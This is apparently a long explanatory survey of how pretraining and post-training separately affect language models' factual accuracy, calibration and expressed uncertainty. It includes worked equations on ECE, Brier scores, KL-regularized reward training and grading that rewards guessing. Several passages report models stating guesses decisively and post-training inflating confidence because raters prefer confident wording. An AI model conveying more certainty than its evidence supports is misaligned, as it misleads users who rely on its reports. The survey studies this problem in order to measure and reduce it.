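# Whether pretraining and instruction tuning separately shape factual accuracy and expressed uncertainty in language models

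## The two training stages and the ways a model can show uncertainty

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next in a text. Developers train one in two broad stages. In the first, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. A common view is that pretraining determines what the model knows, while post-training determines how it talks, including how sure it sounds. If so, developers can correct an overconfident tone without affecting accuracy, but if not, changing the tone may also change the answers.

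### One question through both stages

For a base model, the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" is the start of a document, and an answer is only one possible continuation. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models tend to repeat a question, add further questions, supply background, or give a rambling or unhelpful answer. "Who was the fourth president?" would be a good continuation, since quiz pages list one question after another. An assistant made from the same base model answers that it was Thomas Jefferson and stops.

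The base and chat models may differ much less in knowledge than in behavior. Lin and colleagues had the chat version of Llama 2, a model from Meta, write responses, and checked how the base version ranked each token given the same preceding text. In a response about a dog breed, the base model also ranked the key answer, "Chihuahua", first. The tokens it ranked low were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". Across 1,000 examples, the chat model's token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions. However, this comparison measures only rank, and only within sentences the chat model had already begun. If both models rank "Chihuahua" first, it counts as a match even when the base model gives it a probability of 40% and the chat model gives it 95%.

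Researchers usually show a base model a few example questions with answers to get a usable answer from it. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, does this because, without examples, a wrong answer could reflect either missing knowledge or a failure to follow the format. But in *ListQA*, as in many such comparisons, the tuned model gets the question without examples. The two models therefore receive different prompts, and a difference in prompts alone can change a confidence score substantially.

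### What each kind of training does

Pretraining minimises a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, on every token of the training text:

$$-\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

Here $p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a textbook sentence reads "the third president was Thomas Jefferson". If the model gave "Jefferson" a probability of 0.4, the penalty is 0.92, and if it gave 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. Training makes small adjustments to the network's weights to lower the total penalty. Nobody labels the sentence as true, and training on a web page that names the wrong president makes the model give that wrong name a higher probability.

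Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. It uses the same next-token loss, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), but trains the model on prompts paired with the responses a good assistant would give. Special formatting tokens separate the instruction from the response. This is instruction tuning in the strict sense, although many papers call any fully post-trained model "instruction-tuned".

Preference tuning uses comparisons in which people, or another model, judge which of two responses to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the chosen and rejected responses. Both methods act on whole responses. If judges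 prefer "Thomas Jefferson" to "I think it may have been Jefferson", training favours the shorter, unhedged wording, since both responses name the same president.

The last common ingredient is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a fixed rule. For example, a program might check the final number in a math solution and reward the model only if that number is correct.

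A recent family of models from the Allen Institute for AI shows why "two stages" is a simplification. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these models, whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining ran on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, a stage that taught the model to handle long documents, and then supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the largest model, the stages up to the finished base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The midtraining data included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Because the Olmo 3 base model has already seen assistant-like text, comparing it with its tuned version will understate the effect of such text.

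Public checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from successive points in training, can help researchers trace a change to a specific stage, such as supervised fine-tuning, instead of to post-training in general. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses three base models whose developers released a checkpoint after each post-training stage. However, post-training recipes differ, so a finding from one recipe may not apply to others. For example, Apertus, an open model, went through reinforcement learning before direct preference optimization (DPO), and one branch of Olmo 3 received reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning.

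### Ways to read a model's uncertainty

The most direct measure is the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. A long answer multiplies many numbers below one, so researchers often take the geometric mean. For an answer of $m$ tokens with probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes it as

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln \ell_i\right)$$

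The probability a model assigns to an answer depends heavily on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and changed only the preceding prompt, keeping each answer and its correctness label fixed. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The shift was weaker but still present in the base versions of the five models. Researchers who report "the probability of the answer" therefore need to specify which prompt preceded it.

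Wording is a further difficulty. "Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" are one answer and two strings, and each string takes a share of the probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add the shares up. If $B_x(z)$ is the meaning of the string $z$ as a reply to question $x$, then answer $k$ has the probability

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p_\theta(z \mid x)$$

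The values of $\pi_x$ for all possible answers make up the model's answer distribution. Nobody can list every string, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the distribution by drawing 50 responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. On factual questions, they use another language model to group the responses by meaning.

The simplest way to summarize a set of repeated samples is to measure how often they agree. If the most common answer appears in six of ten samples, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) assigns it a confidence of 0.6. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) draw 20 more answers and calculate confidence as one minus the fraction that contradict the first answer. Their method counts "August 4, 1961"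 as support for "1961" as a birth date, while a stricter grouping might treat the two as different answers.

An answer distribution has a top answer and a spread, and either can change without the other. Entropy, $-\sum_k \pi_x(k)\ln \pi_x(k)$, grows as probability is spread more evenly. If a model gives Jefferson a probability of 0.4 and Monroe, Adams and Washington 0.2 each, the entropy is 1.33. If Jefferson rises to 0.85 and the others fall to 0.05 each, the entropy falls to 0.59, but the top answer stays the same.

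Researchers can also have the model judge an answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give the model a question with a proposed answer, offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measure the probability the model assigns to "(A)", which they call P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. It improved when the prompt included examples and, on short-answer tasks, when the prompt listed several other answers the model had sampled for the same question.

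The remaining measures come from the text a user sees. Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model produces on request. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 publications on stated confidence and found that 61% of the methods used numbers, which are easy to extract and score.

Hedges such as "I think" or "possibly" are closer to ordinary speech and harder to score. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a split among readers of the same word, with some taking it to mean a probability near 0% and others near 50%. Yona and colleagues deal with this variation by defining a claim's decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign it from the response alone. They have a language model estimate that probability and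 checked its estimates against survey data on how people interpret common hedges.

Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is not known, as distinct from refusing a harmful request. It complicates every other measure because an unanswered question has no answer to score. In the experiments of Yona and colleagues, the models declined about 1% of questions under a plain prompt and 10% under a prompt that asked them to hedge when unsure, and those questions dropped out of the results. A model can also raise its accuracy on the questions it attempts by attempting fewer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

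These measures can disagree about a single reply. One prompt in Kadavath and colleagues' study lists five suggestions for the third president: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. In the table, these serve as five samples from a model that then answers "Thomas Jefferson". The values for the other measures are invented.

| Measure | What the researcher reads | Value |
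|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Geometric mean over the tokens of "Thomas Jefferson", after a bare question | 0.15 |
| Agreement among samples | Two samples out of five | 0.40 |
| P(True) | Probability of "(A) True" for "Thomas Jefferson" | 0.55 |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked | 0.95 |
| Hedges | None, so a reader takes the claim as certain | about 1 |
| Abstention | None | – |

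All the measurements in the table are correct, but a researcher who used only the second row would conclude that the model is unsure, while one who used only the fourth would conclude that it is confident. The disagreement usually runs in this direction. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found confidence expressed in words less reliable than confidence read from token probabilities, and more prone to overstatement.

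### Scoring confidence against the truth and against the model

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

so that of all the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Researchers sort $N$ answers into groups $\mathcal{B}_1, \dots, \mathcal{B}_M$ of similar confidence and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

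$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|\mathcal{B}_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(\mathcal{B}_m) - \text{conf}(\mathcal{B}_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 40% confidence, and 18 of them (45%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. These errors don't cancel in the ECE because it uses absolute values, but they partly cancel in the overall averages of 70% confidence and 66% accuracy.

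A model that answers 66% of questions correctly would have an ECE of zero if it gave every answer 66% confidence, but that confidence would not help tell right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6, and they distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. In the studies of factual questions that they reviewed, the values were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

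The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a confidence of 0.5 on every answer scores 0.25. The model with two levels of confidence scores 0.202. If it gave 66% confidence on every answer, its ECE would be perfect, but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.224. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training a model to minimise the squared error between its stated confidence and its correctness in effect uses such a rule.

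The choice of ECE formula has a relatively small effect. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each group, while others use equal ranges of confidence. Kim and Kang found that switching between ways of estimating ECE changed the gap between stated and token confidence by 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the text in front of the answer changed it by 0.287.

Faithfulness leaves the truth out altogether. It asks whether the wording of a response matches the model's own answer distribution. For a response $R$ that makes a set of claims $\mathcal{A}(R)$, Yona, Aharoni and Geva define it as

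$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}(R)} \bigl|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

where $\text{dec}(A)$ is the decisiveness of a claim and $\text{conf}(A)$ is the agreement among samples. A flat "It was Thomas Jefferson" from the model in the table has a decisiveness of 1 against an agreement of 0.4, so its faithfulness is 0.4. The reply is correct and still misrepresents the model. "I think it was Jefferson, but I'm not sure", which a reader might take as 50%, would score 0.9.

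A model that has learned the wrong fact might produce "James Monroe" in 19 samples out of 20. If it states this answer without hedging, its faithfulness is 0.95, but the answer is wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. Rewording the answer would help only if the new wording drew on something other than the answer distribution. A model can therefore be almost perfectly faithful and badly calibrated if many of the answers it gives consistently are false.

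In practice, the more common failure is for a model to answer decisively even when its sampled answers conflict. Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five Gemini and GPT models with a plain prompt and found no hedges, even on questions where this happened. On a version of the faithfulness score that weights all levels of confidence equally, a model that always answers decisively scores 0.5, and these models scored between 0.52 and 0.57.

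### The hypothesis and the three claims

The idea that the two stages divide the work this way is well known from *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the training that follows, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They argued that, if so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 selected prompts and responses, with no preference tuning, and human judges rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Lin and colleagues took their own token comparison as further support for the hypothesis.

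The hypothesis leaves much about facts and confidence open. The human judges chose the response they preferred, which is different from checking facts. "Knowledge" might mean the facts stored in the weights or the answers the model gives, and a model can store a fact without producing it when asked. The hypothesis does not mention confidence. Treating confidence as another matter of format is an extra assumption, and a doubtful one, because the spread of the answer distribution is also a kind of confidence and does not depend on phrasing. It is clearer to split the common view into three claims that can be tested separately.

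The answers claim is that pretraining sets the answer distribution, and therefore factual accuracy. The claim would be weakened if a tuned model without search tools got facts right that its base model got wrong, or the reverse, by a margin too large for differences in prompting to explain. A change in the spread of the distribution would also count against the claim as stated. If post-training raises the probability of the correct answer, Jefferson, from 0.4 to 0.85, a user who takes the most common of many samples sees no difference, but a user who takes a single sample gets the right president more than twice as often. A weaker version of the claim, limited to the top answer, would be consistent with that finding.

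The expression claim is that post-training determines how a model expresses uncertainty in words. This would be less plausible if base models, once shown the format, already hedged in the same places as their tuned versions and gave similar confidence numbers, or if researchers could trace a tuned model's habits of confidence to its pretraining text. A model like Olmo 3 provides a less clear test because its base version has already trained on instruction data.

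The independence claim is that developers can change a model's answers without changing how it expresses uncertainty, and vice versa. It is separate from the answers and expression claims, because post-training might alter both accuracy and tone through changes that developers can make one at a time. If training only on hedges changed which answers the model gives, that would count against independence. Testing whether new facts change the tone needs more care, because a faithful model's wording should follow its answer distribution. A model that learns who the third president was should sound more confident about him. New facts count against independence only if the model also starts to sound more confident on questions where its answer distribution has not changed.

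## What each training objective rewards, in theory

Pretraining and reward-based post-training favour different answer distributions. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the text, so it penalises overconfidence. The average reward in post-training is highest when the model always gives the response with the best expected score, even if that response is often wrong.

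### Why next-token training should produce calibrated answers

Take all the questions on which a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, and suppose the top answer is right on only 60% of them. The loss would fall if the model gave those answers less probability. To see this, multiply the probability of the top answer by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to one. For questions with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the average loss changes by

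$$\ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\varepsilon}) - a\,\varepsilon$$

The slope of this expression at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $c - a$, so if confidence and accuracy differ, a small change in one direction lowers the loss. In the example, the best change lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6, which reduces the loss by 0.023 per question.

For a multiple-choice question, the model can make this change by lowering the probability of one token, such as "B". This is harder for free-form answers because "It was Thomas Jefferson" and "It was James Monroe" begin with the same words, and a model that writes one token at a time has to adjust its probabilities before it reaches the name. Nakkiran and colleagues, who group responses by meaning to get the answer distribution, propose a three-step explanation of how calibration can still arise. They have proved only one of the steps in full.

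The proved step is that a model is calibrated on its top answers exactly when no reweighting of the kind above would lower its loss, a property called local loss optimality. The proof works for any way of grouping responses, and an approximate version covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining finds every reweighting that is easy for the model to learn. They think this is plausible because it requires only that the model have no easy improvements left, not that it be the best possible overall. Błasiok and colleagues had earlier proved a weaker result of the same type.

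The last step says when the reweighting is easy. Let $g$ be the probability that the response, given the words so far, will end in the top answer. Up to rescaling, the model has to multiply each next-token probability by

$$1 + (e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\,g$$

In the example, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 0.64. If the response so far is "It was Thomas", $g$ is close to 1 and the factor is close to 0.64. If it is "It was James", $g$ is close to 0 and the factor is close to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model that can compute $g$ throughout the response needs only a small extra calculation, but they do not prove that the model will learn it in training. For their experiments, they simplify the condition. The model must be able to predict its own answer distribution from the question alone, but it does not have to know which answer is right.

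The theory covers only the top answer, so it doesn't guarantee that an answer with a probability of 0.1 is right 10% of the time. It also applies only to questions like those in the training text. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, falls outside that range, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration there.

### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contain factual questions and two contain math problems. The researchers asked the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for math, after written-out reasoning (chain-of-thought). Every prompt included five worked examples, which removes one common difference in how base and tuned models are prompted. However,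 the tuned models also received formatting instructions and a chat layout.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration did not clearly depend on model size or accuracy. A small base model can therefore be wrong much more often than a large one and still be about as well calibrated, because its answer distribution is correspondingly spread out.

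Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. To find out which kind of tuning was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this result because supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one recipe on one base model, so measurements of other model pairs are needed to show how general the pattern is.

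Miscalibration doesn't always come from post-training. Chain-of-thought made even base models underconfident on math problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer among a base model's 50 samples was almost always right, but it often led by only a modest margin. A model is underconfident if, for example, its most common answer appears in 60% of samples but is right 95% of the time. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately. The theory accounts for this difference, because a model that needs several steps to reach an answer usually can't predict that answer in advance.

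Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly by training a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to produce the model's own answers straight from the question. The models were well calibrated where the add-on closely matched their answers. The add-on did worst with chain-of-thought and with full-sentence answers from the smallest model, and calibration was also poor in those cases. The experiment covered 15 combinations of model and answer style on a single math dataset, so it supports the condition but doesn't show that it causes good calibration.

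### How reward training reweights answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without it, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If $p_0(a)$ is the starting probability of answer $a$, $R(a)$ is its expected reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

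$$\sum_a p(a)R(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The probabilities must add up to one, which brings in a constant $\lambda$. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, setting the derivative with respect to $p(a)$ to zero gives

$$R(a) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $p(a)$ and collecting the constants gives

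$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

The new probability is proportional to the old one times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. DPO aims at the same optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula through earlier work in statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose that on each of 1,000 questions a model gives its three candidate answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that each candidate is right that often. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nothing in the questions helps the model tell the 600 on which its favourite is right from the rest, so the expected rewards are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the calculation is:

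| Answer | Old probability | Expected reward | Old probability × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 403.4 = 242.1 | 0.975 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 20.1 = 6.0 | 0.024 |
| Last | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.27 | 0.001 |

The top answer is still right 60% of the time, but the model now gives it a probability of 97%. The expected calibration error on these questions rises from zero to about 0.37. The accuracy of a single sampled answer rises from 46% to 59%.

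The size of the effect depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the top answer's probability would rise only to 0.68, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it would reach 0.999.

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reweighted model as a Bayesian posterior, with the starting model as the prior. This helps explain the overconfidence. A posterior is calibrated if the factor that updates it measures new evidence, but the rewards in the example only repeat information already in the starting probabilities, so the formula counts that information twice.

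For the answers claim, the implication is mixed. The claim as stated, that pretraining sets the whole answer distribution, cannot hold for a model that has had much reward training. The weaker version, limited to the top answer, survives in this example because the answer with the highest probability also has the highest expected reward. It can fail elsewhere. According to the formula, answer $b$ overtakes answer $a$ when

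$$R(b) - R(a) > \beta \ln\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}$$

If the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and $\beta = 0.1$, an extra reward of 0.07 for the second answer is enough to make it the more likely one. This could happen on questions where the base model favours a popular misconception and the reward favours the truth. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, training can change the ratio between two answers by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a correct answer that starts out a million times less likely than a wrong one remains less likely.

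Under the formula, rewarding tone can also change a model's answers, which bears on the independence claim. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Suppose a model answers Jefferson or Monroe with probability 0.5 each, and hedges one in five of its Jefferson answers but four in five of its Monroe answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.1 for any unhedged reply would raise the probability of Jefferson to 0.64, even though the bonus doesn't depend on which president the reply names. If the model hedged both answers equally often, the bonus would change only the tone. Whether tone and answers can be separated therefore depends partly on how closely the starting model links them.

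### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the exact optimum, which actual training may not reach. Researchers disagree about how well the penalty preserves the spread of answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability at the optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers. That is true only in a narrow sense, because the remaining probability can be tiny, like the 0.001 kept by the last answer in the example. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes the model toward a few answers, and that the penalty only opposes this push. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when $\beta$ is small and the network can't represent the ideal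 distribution, training tends toward a model that repeats very few correct outputs.

Raising $\beta$ enough to preserve the model's starting distribution can also keep the model from improving. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of $\beta$ on a model with half a billion parameters. At $\beta = 0.3$, the model kept its original diversity on a planning task and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On a math task, it solved only 20.7% at the same setting, compared with 81.6% for a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training. Unlike most factual questions, these tasks have many correct solutions.

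Calibration depends on the training algorithm as well as the objective. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of responses and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict probabilities on synthetic data, with and without this division. Expected calibration error was 0.239 with it and 0.002 without it, while accuracy was 0.751 both times. Developers can therefore remove this kind of overconfidence by dropping the division, without losing accuracy.

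### Why calibrated models still make errors

A calibrated model can be wrong most of the time. If it has no information about a person's birthday and must name a date, it minimizes its expected cross-entropy loss by giving each of 365 dates the same probability. The model is then perfectly calibrated, because each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but a sampled answer is wrong 364 times out of 365.

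Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a general lower bound on a base model's errors. They use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood, and their argument compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Take a test set made up half of true statements and half of random errors, and use the language model as a classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid responses, then

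$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

If the classifier does no better than chance, its misclassification rate is one half, and the bound on the error rate is close to one. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing how much of the model's output lies above the threshold with how much of the training text does. Kalai and colleagues show, by the same slope argument as before, that cross-entropy training should keep $\delta$ small. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because its output no longer resembles the training text.

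The bound is more concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2024), whose result the new paper extends, linked errors to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses that share to estimate how often a new question will concern a fact missing from the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

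The full theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the number of training examples grows, so the bound is weak for small datasets. If $\delta$ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models invented more about concepts that were rarer in pretraining data. These results fit the argument but don't test the exact figure.

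Kalai and colleagues point out that language models need not hallucinate, since a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and decline the rest. Such a system would not be calibrated in their sense, so post-training has to break the match with the training text to replace errors with abstention.

### Why grading can reward guessing

In practice, post-trained models still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold $t$ in the question. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

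$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.5$ the penalty is one point, and an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.2. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is three points (the paper's text gives two, but the formula gives three), and the same answer is worth −0.6. The model should then abstain.

If developers use such a grade as the reward, the reweighting formula shows how it affects both abstention and confidence. Suppose a model starts by abstaining 20% of the time and divides the rest among three answers in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with each answer right that often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the results are:

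| Grading | Expected score of the top answer | New probability of the top answer | New probability of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for errors | 0.6 | 0.974 | 0.001 |
| Penalty of 1 ($t = 0.5$) | 0.2 | 0.946 | 0.053 |
| Penalty of 3 ($t = 0.75$) | −0.6 | 0.006 | 0.994 |

Ordinary grading almost eliminates abstention, and the strictest rule makes it nearly universal. The penalty also divides every difference in expected score by $1-t$, which concentrates the model's probability even more on the top answer when it does answer. With $t = 0.5$, the top answer takes 99.9% of the probability that remains after abstention. A model could therefore abstain at the right times and still be overconfident when confidence is measured by agreement among samples. Rewarding accurate statements of confidence addresses a different part of the problem.

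One objection to this explanation is that models do not usually train on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. This gives developers a reason to favour models that guess, but it does not show how much any model changed as a result. Such scoring affects a model directly when a program checks its final answers during training and sets the reward. Otherwise, it affects the model through developers' choices about which models and methods to keep. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found that none of the nine recent model reports they reviewed included calibration, which gives some support to this indirect effect.

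Kalai and colleagues argue that adding tests for hallucination would not be enough, because a model that guesses would still score higher on all the other tests. They therefore want to change how the main tests are graded. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would rather have leaderboards add a calibration score, and they consider the two proposals compatible. Search tools do not remove the incentive to guess, since a model still gains by guessing when its search fails.

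A more serious limit is that the analysis covers only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models can also hedge or leave out doubtful details. Their argument explains why a model would guess a date, but it explains much less about why the model would state that guess with certainty. Raters' preference for confident answers could produce the confident wording even if every benchmark changed its grading.

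### Whether a model treats its own guesses as evidence

A forum post titled *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* offers another explanation for the tone. During pretraining, the text before each token comes from outside the model and often contains information the model lacks. If a physics professor writes that a certain method is the standard one, it probably is, and the rest of the document will assume so. The model therefore learns to rely on earlier text to predict what follows. When it generates a reply, it relies on text it wrote itself. Any fact in that text that the model had not stored is a guess, but the model continues as if an informed author had supplied it. The post argues that instruction tuning makes this worse by steering the model toward the voice of an expert, who has little reason to doubt or correct a statement.

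Pretraining could produce an overconfident tone even if every next-token probability were right. An encyclopedia states a birthday flatly because an editor looked it up. A base model that hasn't stored the date spreads its probability over many dates, samples one, and continues in the same flat tone, since encyclopedias seldom express doubt after giving a date. Similarly, the frequency of "I don't know" in the training text reflects what the writers knew, not what the model has stored. Pretraining can thus calibrate the model's probabilities over answers while doing little to make its wording reflect them. If so, some of the overconfident tone comes from pretraining, contrary to the expression claim, and post-training strengthens it by favoring text that sounds like an expert.

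The post presents no experiments, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report a related study in which instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This would follow from the post's argument if tuning teaches a model to treat the assistant's words as an expert's. It would also follow if tuning simply rewarded assistants for standing by what they had written. Comparing these models with base models, using the same answers attributed to different speakers, would help separate the two explanations.

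The post's argument cannot explain all overconfidence. A one-word answer has no sampled text before it, yet Nakkiran and colleagues found miscalibration in tuned models that answered in a word or phrase. Reward training explains that miscalibration more easily. Base models in the same study became underconfident after writing long chains of thought, but this may not be evidence against the post. The study measured agreement among separate samples, and a model could be overconfident within each sample while the samples disagree.

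Training can also remove the habit. One reply to the post cites a reasoning trace from OpenAI's o1 in which the model begins to state a fact, stops, and works it out instead. This is consistent with the post, which claims only that models will not express doubt by default. The post adds that training them to do so is difficult because the people who write the examples need to know both what is true and what the model knows.

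## Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions

A direct way to see what post-training changes is to ask a base model and its tuned version the same questions. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with Anthropic's own models. The base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while the versions trained with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated. One adjustment largely corrected them on three separate tests. The researchers raised the temperature $T$ from 1 to 2.5, which changes each probability to

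$$p_T(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly across the answers without changing their order. In the earlier example of reward training, where the top answer's probability rose from 0.6 to 0.975, a temperature of 4 would bring the three answers back to 0.63, 0.25 and 0.12. The correction's success suggests that RLHF mainly exaggerated differences between probabilities that were already sound.

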